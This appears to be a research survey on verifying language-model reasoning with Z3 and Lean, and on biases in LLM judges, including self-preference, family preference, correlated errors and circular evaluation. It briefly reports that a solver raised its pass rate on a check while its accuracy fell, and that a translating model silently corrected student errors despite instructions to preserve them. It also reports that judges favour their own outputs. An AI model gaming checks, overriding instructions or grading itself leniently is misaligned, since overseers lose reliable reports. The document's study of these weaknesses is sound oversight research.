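A step can fail because it contradicts earlier statements, because the model finds no premises that support it (an "ungrounded" step), or because the model can't translate it. "Charlie is at most 15" doesn't contradict the premise above, although Feng and colleagues write that it would, because an age of 10 satisfies both statements. Z3 would report a contradiction only if the premise also gave a minimum age, which most people would assume. The false step should still fail as ungrounded, unless the model invents a premise to support it.

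The table shows how often whole traces passed when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and translated them. The last two columns follow from the other figures. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Traces that pass | Accuracy, all traces | Accuracy, passing traces | Right-answer traces that pass | Wrong-answer traces that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, logic puzzles | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 56 | 11 |
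| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 26 | 21 |
| SARA, tax law | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 17 | 10 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that passing the check strongly predicts a right answer, but their results show this only on the logic puzzles. On the other two datasets, traces with right answers passed only slightly more often than traces with wrong ones, and balanced accuracy was about 0.52 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These figures are based on whether the final answer was right, not on human judgments of the steps, so some of the rejected traces with right answers may have had unsupported reasoning.

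The verdict also depends heavily on the premises the model adds. Without them, only 3.3 percent of traces passed on the logic puzzles, 2.9 percent on the biomedical questions and 0.6 percent on tax law. Like a strong reader, the model can supply what the trace left out. A language-model judge checked the added premises and found 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense ones acceptable. The method therefore still relies on a judge, because Z3 can prove that a step follows from a premise but can't check whether the premise is acceptable.

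A solver can also get better at passing the check without answering more accurately. When the solver revised its logic-puzzle traces after seeing the errors, the pass rate rose from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, while answer accuracy fell from 75.8 to 74.1 percent.

### Translating a step into Lean

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives mathematicians a more powerful checker. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules of logic. Lean's main library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

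*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a solution into a small theorem. If the solver rearranges an inequality, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one the statement to prove. An automated prover then tries to prove the theorem. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, the proof succeeded, or the proof failed. Provers completed more than 80 percent of the proofs within a limited number of attempts.

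A failed proof doesn't show that a step is wrong, because the translation may be false even when the step is true, or the prover may run out of attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score. They combine this score with one from a process reward model to get an estimate based partly on proofs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *FaithSieve* how well Lean-based verdicts match expert labels. Their system breaks each step into single inferences, and a language model picks out suspicious ones and some of the inferences before them. The system translates these into Lean, and a language model checks whether each Lean statement means the same as the original inference. The system then tries to prove or disprove the statement and returns "inconclusive" if it can do neither. A calculator handles purely numerical claims.

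Doctoral students in mathematics labelled GPT-4o's proofs of 350 olympiad-style problems. The table shows how often each method, using GPT-5.4, agreed with them.

| Method | Sound or flawed (%) | Exact location of the first error, or none (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole proof | 88.3 | 72.3 |
| Judge reviews single inferences, no formal checks | 88.0 | 73.4 |
| Full system | 93.7 | 81.4 |
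| Full system with the translation check removed or loosened | 86.3 | 70.9 |

The full system and the judge that read the whole proof each caught 189 of the 197 flawed proofs. Of the 153 sound proofs, the system accepted 139 and the judge accepted 120. The system's advantage therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms, perhaps because a formal proof can show that a suspicious-looking step is valid.

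The system selected only 31.5 percent of the inferences for formal checking, and a language model made the final decision when the formal evidence was inconclusive. Translating whole proofs is harder. In *ProofFlow* (2025), the best method produced code that Lean could compile for 37.5 percent of proofs in five attempts. A method that translated proofs one step at a time managed 0.5 percent, mostly because the model couldn't keep the indentation consistent.

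Researchers can have a model write the Lean code and the prose together, so that neither has to be translated afterwards. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this, requiring each Lean step to have a matching explanation in ordinary mathematical language. Lean's results then provide labels for training a process reward model, though the trained model's scores are again judgments rather than formal checks.

### When the translation changes the step

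A mistranslation can make a statement false or make it trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) translates "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" into Lean in three ways:

- **Intended meaning:** if the set isn't empty, it has a point where the function is at least as large as at every other point.
- **Missing condition:** the same statement without the requirement that the set isn't empty.
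- **Reversed order:** for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as large.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The version with the missing condition is false because an empty set has no points. Nobody can prove it, so someone may notice the mistake. The reversed version is trivially true because each point can be compared with itself. A prover would prove it at once without showing anything about a maximum. In a pilot test on graduate-level analysis, 19 percent of the translations changed the meaning.

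The example also shows why an instruction to translate literally isn't enough. The English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which mathematicians take for granted, so a faithful translation has to add it. But a model that fills in what the writer meant may also correct the writer's mistakes.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) measured how faithfully a language model translated steps from students' linear algebra proofs into Lean. The model translated only 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 wrong ones, a rate about eleven times higher. In 12 cases it silently fixed a small error, such as a missing transpose that made two matrices impossible to multiply. Lean couldn't compile the statement as the student wrote it, so the model changed it until it compiled, despite instructions to preserve mistakes.

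When the translation was faithful, the system rejected only 40 of 1,020 correct steps and accepted one wrong step, which it had wrongly treated as a known fact and never checked. These figures exclude mistranslated steps, and the researchers had prepared a library of useful lemmas for the course's questions. Model-written traces on unfamiliar problems could be harder to check.

Several systems try to catch such changes. *HERMES* (2025) translates the Lean statement back into prose and has a language model compare it with the original. *Magenta* (2026) instructs its judge to approve a faithful translation even when the answer it contains is wrong. But these safeguards rely on language models too. Experts who reviewed 135 of Wang and colleagues' translations found 20 unfaithful ones, 13 of which the system's own check had accepted.

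Even a faithful translation can combine several inferences into one check. Suppose a trace derives *b* from *a* and then *c* from *b*. A proof that *a* implies *c* doesn't show that either step was valid, because the prover may have taken another route. Wang and colleagues found that their system's accuracy at locating errors fell from 81.4 to 60.9 percent when it worked with the original steps instead of single inferences.

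### The OpenAI manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not.

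The three papers with errors all lacked Lean code, which is weak evidence that Lean catches errors. If errors were unrelated to whether a paper had Lean code, three independent errors would all fall in papers without it about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The chance would be higher if the three papers shared one mistake.

Lean code also doesn't always cover a paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture.

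A reader therefore has to compare the code's theorem with the one in the paper, then compile the code, before relying on it. This comparison can be difficult even for experts. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, which rules out many false statements but not one that was accidentally too easy to prove.

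Compiling a proof can also require a lot of computing resources. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it before getting access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Code that compiles may still lack a complete proof. Lean provisionally accepts a theorem with the placeholder "sorry" where its proof should be, and the code can add its own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Xena notes that Lean has also had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can let an invalid proof through.

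If the statement matches and the compiled proof has no such gaps or added axioms, the code is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. That is usually what mathematicians want to know, but it doesn't show that the manuscript's argument is sound. Guo and colleagues point out that most translation systems aim to produce working Lean code for a theorem, not to follow someone's reasoning. The formal proof may fill a gap in the manuscript or use a different argument. The manuscripts are also finished papers, so even a line-by-line check would test the write-up and not the trace in which the model found the result.

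### Reasoning that checkers don't cover

Some of the limits depend on how much mathematics people have formalised so far. Liu and colleagues found Lean less suited to geometry and combinatorics than to algebra and number theory, and Wang and colleagues leave geometry, combinatorics and university subjects with many specialised definitions for future work. Larger libraries should help, but for now, according to Xena, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what is in mathlib.

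A larger library won't show whether a premise is true of the world. When GPT-5.2 applied a theory of moderate supersonic speeds to much faster flight, a checker could have confirmed every line of algebra. To catch the mistake, the checker would have needed a correct formal statement of where the theory applies, which someone would have had to write. The same problem arises with medical evidence, the interpretation of laws and most common-sense assumptions.

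Traces also contain plans, such as "try small cases first", which are neither true nor false. A checker can test the calculations that follow, but it can't tell whether the plan was sensible. In a maze, for example, it can confirm that every move is legal even when the route leads away from the exit.

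## Judges that favour their own or related models

Evaluators need language-model judges for questions that checkers can't settle. The judge is often the solver or another model from the same developer, which may make it too generous. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. Family preference is the same tendency towards the output of related models, as when one Qwen model grades another.

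A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so the choice alone doesn't show bias. A judge that is a stronger solver than the model it is compared with should usually pick its own answers. To detect bias, researchers need cases where they know which answer is better.

### Separating bias from being right

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven judge models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, without the models' names. To measure bias, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

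When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the MATH500 competition problems, the choice was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. For example, if a model's answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs and wrong in 5, and it chooses its own answer in 94 of the 95 and 4 of the 5, then about 96 percent of its choices of its own answer are correct, even though it chooses its own answer in 80 percent of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

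Chen and colleagues call these errors harmful self-preference. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem might be fooled by anyone's wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

corrected bias = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

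The table gives four of their results as percentages. The middle column can be calculated from the other two. The raw figures are average probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues counted verdicts.

| Judge and test | Own wrong answer (raw bias) | Other models' wrong answers | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
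| Llama 3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |

Difficulty recognising wrong answers from any model accounts for 34 of the 54 points of Qwen2.5-72B's apparent bias. Llama 3.1-8B judged its own errors slightly more harshly than other models' errors.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only about 10 percent of the self-preference measured across all their tests exceeds this control, but judges differed widely. On MATH500 the average reduction was 98.8 percent, but that includes reductions above 100 percent for judges whose corrected bias was negative. Qwen2.5-72B kept 37 percent of its raw bias, though that estimate comes from only 20 questions. The results were similar when the researchers used only wrong responses whose final answer matched the judge's, so agreement on the answer doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining bias.

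Judges can also be biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers to general requests that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed little preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19 percent of pairs regardless of the order in which the two answers were shown, compared with a baseline of 42 percent for answers by other models. However, the method can't distinguish self-preference from a difference in taste. Claude may have rated the style of its answers lower than the two scoring models did.

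### When a model checks its own work

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared three kinds of judge: the solver itself, other models in its family and models from other families. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main comparison used the 21 that had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and sometimes to reason at length. These 21 came from four families, which the researchers call Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

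Six of the nine tasks were GSM8K, AIME, GPQA, two parts of MMLU and a set of commonsense questions. The other three were sudokus, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Each judge received the question and the solver's response, reasoned about them, and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

Their measure, verifier gain, is the improvement a solver would get if it kept writing solutions until the judge accepted one:

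gain = precision − p

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

Here *p* is the solver's accuracy, and precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right. If a solver is right 60 percent of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, precision is 0.54/0.62 = 0.87 and the gain is 27 points. If the judge's TNR is 0.5 instead, precision is 0.73 and the gain is 13 points. Lu and colleagues ran the procedure on 144 solver-judge pairs with up to ten attempts per problem, and the formula predicted the actual improvements well.

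Models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from using a judge in another family. More accurate solvers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Similarly, post-training raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by an average of 35.4 points, reduced their gains from checking themselves, and made them more useful as judges of other families.

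One explanation is that strong reasoning models have already corrected the errors they can recognise. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but only 1 to 2 percent of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's.

Part of the pattern could arise without bias. A solver that is right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right half the time can gain 50. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, but many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker solvers also make errors that are easier to catch. A fairer test of self-preference would keep the solver fixed and change only the judge.

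Lu and colleagues count the "DeepSeek" models as a separate family from Qwen, but these are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model. If shared origins make judges more lenient, the true difference between related and unrelated judges may be larger than the measured one.

Judges also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Checking a completed sudoku grid, by contrast, is much easier than filling it in.

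These results are relevant to reasoning because the judges read worked solutions. But the correct verdicts were based on the final answers, so the results don't show whether a judge overlooks a false step in its own solution when the answer is right.

### Family preference in general answers

Two studies from 2026 test whether judges favour their own or related models when judging general answer quality, where there is usually no single right answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers to 194 general requests, for 9,312 judgments in all. Every judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, and no judge saw its own output.

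An obvious measure of bias is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others. But that measure also rewards a family for writing better answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62 percent support and the other families 46 percent on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. For Yi, the weakest family, the same calculation gives almost zero. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support that different judges gave the same family:

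| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge (%) | Average support from the other three judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

The Llama difference reflects rounding. All four families now show a preference, which remained after the researchers accounted for human ratings of the answers. The true preference may be larger than these figures, because the judges changed their choice in 55 percent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and each of those pairs counted as a tie.

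Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied newer models on 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Eight models answered every question, then each model scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The researchers used three measures:

- Answer Rank Bias is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank its own model gave it. A positive value means that the model placed its own answer closer to first.
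- Answer Score Bias is the score that the model gave its own answer, minus the average from the other judges, on a scale from 0 to 5.
- Own-Answer Win Rate is how often a model ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7 |
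| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8 |

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The three measures can give very different results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, but ranked them above 94 percent of the competing answers. A strict judge can do both by giving every answer low scores. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers first, but placed them higher than the other judges did.

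Rank bias is hard to compare across judges because a judge can raise its own answers no higher than first place. From the figures, the other judges seem to have placed Opus's answers around second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one position. Its bias of 0.97 is therefore nearly the maximum possible, although it is a third of Sol's.

Naming the authors made little difference. On 200 of the questions, the average rank bias was 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them, so hiding the names is not enough to prevent the preference. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it either.

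Rank bias shows that a model disagrees with the other judges about its own answers, but it doesn't show who is right. A model may write the kind of answer it rates highest, and its standards may be good. A review by physicians would help settle this, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed one.

### Why judges might prefer related models

Judges may favour answers from their own model family because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in each answer, using only the first 400 characters. On average, a judge assigned each token about twice the probability when the answer came from its own family. When they included this difference in their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61 percent. Familiarity may still not cause the preference, because the same qualities could make an answer both predictable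 to a judge and likely to be rated highly.

Judges may also accept reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two models' solutions were. Among models from different families, judges accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. But the measure reflects wording and subject matter as well as reasoning. Awuni and colleagues used the same similarity model on general answers and found no link between similarity and preference. Problems with a single right answer may be different because similar solutions often share a mistake.

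Shared mistakes can make a judge too generous even if it has no preference at all. If the judge believes the same false fact as the solver, it will accept the solver's error as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict:

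similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 60 percent of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 36 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option about 5 percent of the time, so the expected agreement is 41 percent. If they actually agree on 70 percent, their similarity is about 0.49. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give each option.)

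Nine judge models graded free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those by Llama 3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this link is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

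Shared training data could produce all of these similarities, but the evidence for this is less direct. Awuni and colleagues cite research on "preference leakage", a bias that can occur when a judge is also a source of the solver's training data. Both their own study and the one by Lu and colleagues compare existing model families, whose members share training data, design and a developer, so neither can isolate the effect of the data.

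### Using judges from other families

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a different family, and Lu and colleagues' results support it. But Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, so a judge from another family may still share a solver's mistakes. A judge from a third family can also be more similar to one of the solvers it compares than to the other.

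Changing how the judge works has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference in the Qwen models seemed to increase. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria was the winner. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5 percent in strongly biased models.

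### Panels and rotation

A panel averages the verdicts of several judges, so no single judge's preference decides the result, but the choice of judges still affects the scores. If Awuni and colleagues' four judges each have an equal vote, the Gemma judge's preference adds 8.4/4 = 2.1 points to Gemma's average score, while the Llama judge's preference adds about 0.9 to Llama's. A solver with no related judge on the panel gets no such bonus.

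Excluding each solver's own judge from its panel removes the bonus from self-preference. But the solvers then face different panels, and a solver whose own judge is strict is scored more leniently without it.

Panels also do little about mistakes that their members share. If *n* judges have equally variable errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as precise as that of

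n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more judges would never bring this above two.

A full panel takes many judge calls because every judge grades every answer. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) instead assign one judge to each answer and rotate through the panel, so that every judge grades an equal share. They tested this with five models that served as both solvers and judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. For methods that use five judge calls per conversation, the table shows how often each ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

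| Method | Different model in first place (%) |
|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 51.3 |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8 |
| All five judges grade one answer | 27.2 |
| Judges rotate over five answers | 20.0 |

Rotation does best because it evens out differences in the judges' strictness while covering more of the solver's answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance is 0.266 from differences between answers, 0.947 from differences between judges, and 1.486 from other noise. Random assignment includes all three, so its variance is 2.699 divided by the number of judge calls. Rotation cancels the differences between judges, which lowers the 2.699 to 1.752, a reduction of 35 percent.

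Rotation recovers the panel's average opinion, including any bias in it. On MT-Bench, Qwen gave itself 8.02 out of 10, tying for first place, while the other four judges all placed it last. Qwen's own vote still counts for a fifth of its score under rotation, as it does with the full panel. That vote may not reflect self-preference, because Qwen hardly distinguished between the five solvers, scoring them all between 7.87 and 8.02.

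Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct a bias that all the judges share and recommend calibrating the panel against people or expert references. If evaluators measure a judge's error rates separately for each solver, as Fiedler did, leniency towards a related model will appear as a lower true negative rate for that solver, whatever causes the leniency.

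## When the evaluation depends on what it is meant to test

An evaluation is circular when some of the evidence for a score comes from the model or verifier being checked. This can happen even when the solver and the judge have different developers. Human labels can expose a judge's leniency towards a related model because they come from neither model.

### Five forms of circularity

**The verifier supplies reasoning that the trace lacks.** The score then partly measures the verifier. For example, when Yan and colleagues used Phi-4 as a projector, it worked out the missing algebra in the question about quantum noise. Human graders can fill gaps too. To prevent this, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs graded by people, has a rule that if a solver calls a step trivial when it isn't obviously so, the grader must assume that the solver doesn't know how to derive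 it.

In *C²-Faith*, GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores for incomplete solutions and was also one of the three judges tested against them. If GPT-4.1 treats a certain kind of step as unimportant, this will affect both its reference scores and its verdicts. GPT-4.1 was told which steps were missing when it set the reference scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Ansari and colleagues measured each medical judge's bias against the rankings given by seven other judge models. If the seven shared a preference, a judge without that preference would look biased.

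**The same verifier trains the solver and grades it.** Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to reward traces for sufficiency during training and to grade the trained solver. A related problem can occur without training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its solutions using its own feedback. The scores it gave its solutions kept rising while their accuracy stalled.

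**Some tests of judges use language models to write the flawed solutions or grade the judge's explanations.** Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write circular solutions, then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether a judge's explanation identifies the error in an answer. When the researchers planted the error themselves, they give Claude the type of error and the correct answer to compare the explanation with. On outside benchmarks, where nobody has annotated the errors, a judge that shares Claude's misunderstanding of an answer could pass.

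### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Suppose experts have identified 60 sound reasoning traces and 40 flawed ones. Two judges both accept all 60 sound traces and the same 20 flawed ones. Because they agree on every trace, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is at its maximum of 1, even though each judge misses half of the flawed traces.

Now suppose each judge still misses half of the flawed traces, but independently of the other. They now agree on 80 of the 100 traces, and both accept only 10 flawed ones. Of the traces that both accept, 14 percent are flawed, compared with 25 percent for the judges that always agree.

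A judge's agreement with itself is no better evidence. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two that were highly consistent when asked again but severely biased by the order of the answers.

Real panels share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9 percent of those verdicts were correct. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than the panel's verdicts overall, which were 72.0 percent accurate. The best single judge reached 71.8 percent, so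 adding the other eight barely improved overall accuracy. Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings, because people also disagree about many of these sentences.

Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Their average accuracy was 92 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5 percent accurate, while a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3 percent accurate, so greater independence helps only if the added judges are accurate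 enough.

### Testing whether models fail independently

Two models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the narrower hypothesis that, among equally difficult questions, the models fail independently of each other.

They define a question's difficulty *d* as the share of the remaining models that get it wrong. From this they estimate the two models' probabilities of failing, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Their Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) is the average over all questions of

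(1 − d)ʷ × (F − p₁ × p₂)

where *F* is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise, and *w* controls how much extra weight easy questions get. Suppose *w* is 1. If *d*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are all 0.1, a joint failure contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89. If they are all 0.8, it contributes only 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07.

A second measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), tests whether the models choose the same wrong option. For each question that both get wrong, it adds

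−log(c) × (S − c)

and then divides the total by the number of all questions. Here *S* is 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the probability of a match by chance, given how popular each wrong option is with the other models. With nine equally popular wrong options, *c* is 1/9 and a match adds 1.95. If one wrong option is so popular that *c* is 0.8, a match adds only 0.04.

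To get a p-value for either measure, the researchers simulate independent models many times and count how often the simulated value is at least as high as the real one. They also correct for testing many pairs.

A study of 18 models from six families found significant dependence within families and between some frontier models from different developers, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three models then judged answers to other questions. For each solver, the study measured how far a judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, fell below its overall precision. This shortfall tended to be larger for solvers that shared more errors with the judge, with rank correlations of 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG, two measures of shared error. On MATH-500, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

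These correlations are weaker evidence of leniency than they appear, because precision also depends on the solver's accuracy. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 has a precision of 0.98 for a solver that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.87 for one that is right 60 percent of the time. The judge is equally strict with both, but the weaker solver also makes more errors that the judge could share. The BEI result for MATH-500 also depends on the choice of *w*, since only *w* = 1 gave a significant correlation among the six values tested.

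Kuai and colleagues used their measures to give less weight to judges that shared errors with each other or with the solver. This raised accuracy from 84.7 percent for a majority vote to 88.2 percent. But weighting the judges by their accuracy alone gave 88.1 percent, so accounting for shared errors added only 0.1 percentage points.

The test can find errors that a pair of models shares beyond what is common to the group, but it can't find errors that all 18 models share. If every model makes the same mistake, the test treats the question as very difficult and gives the shared failure little or no weight.

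### Judges that agreed with one another but not with the labels

Judges may also agree because they all lack the same information. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether solvers settle on an answer before their traces reach it. That question is about whether the solver used its written steps, not whether the steps are correct.

After each step, the probability the solver gave to the right answer was estimated from its internal state. A program counted the solver as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the trace yet. It sorted mismatches between the two into five overlapping types. In "premature convergence", the solver commits at least two steps before stating the answer. In a "confabulated step", there is a mismatch but the probability barely changes.

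Three judges labelled 300 cases, and each pair agreed on 77 to 82 percent. But their majority label matched the program's label only 24 percent of the time. The judges chose premature convergence in 82 percent of their verdicts, while confabulated steps were the most common type in the program's step-by-step results. Li and colleagues conclude that confabulated steps look like real reasoning to anyone who has only the text. They attribute the mismatch to a limit of oversight rather than a failure of their labels, but this assumes the labels are right.

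There are several reasons to doubt that:

- The judges gave each trace one label, while the program's main results count individual steps. A trace that commits early can contain dozens of confabulated steps, so both labels can fit.
- The types overlap heavily. Among 12,004 traces, premature convergence never occurred without another type.
- The internal signal tracks the answer's wording and can miss the reasoning. In one trace, the solver derived a lower bound of 16 from a standard inequality, but the estimated probability stayed at 0.00 until the next sentence stated that the minimum was 16.
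- Three people also labelled 100 cases. Li and colleagues report how well these people agreed with one another, but not how well they agreed with the program.

The labels seem to carry some real information. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step left the solver 7.8 percentage points more accurate than cutting it at a random step, so many of these steps probably weren't needed. The 24 percent figure doesn't show whether the judges or the labels were wrong, but it does show that judges can agree closely with each other and still agree very little with another measure of the same thing.

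### Whether the problem is one of principle

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that even an excellent judge would not solve the problem. In their view, a claim is justified only if valid rules of inference connect it to observations. A sensor or database query provides observations, and a sorting program computes something from them, but a language model only generates new claims. They call it "semantic laundering" when a system passes a weakly supported claim through a tool and then treats it as well supported, although the tool added nothing to justify it.

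Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The system treats the outputs of models and tools as the same type of claim.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation.
3. It lets claims generated by models affect which other claims it accepts.

Suppose one model claims that a derivation is sound, and a second model, used as a tool, agrees. The system records the agreement as an observation and gives the first claim more credit. But this only uses one generated claim to justify another, without observing anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that stronger models and calibrated judges can't remove this circularity.

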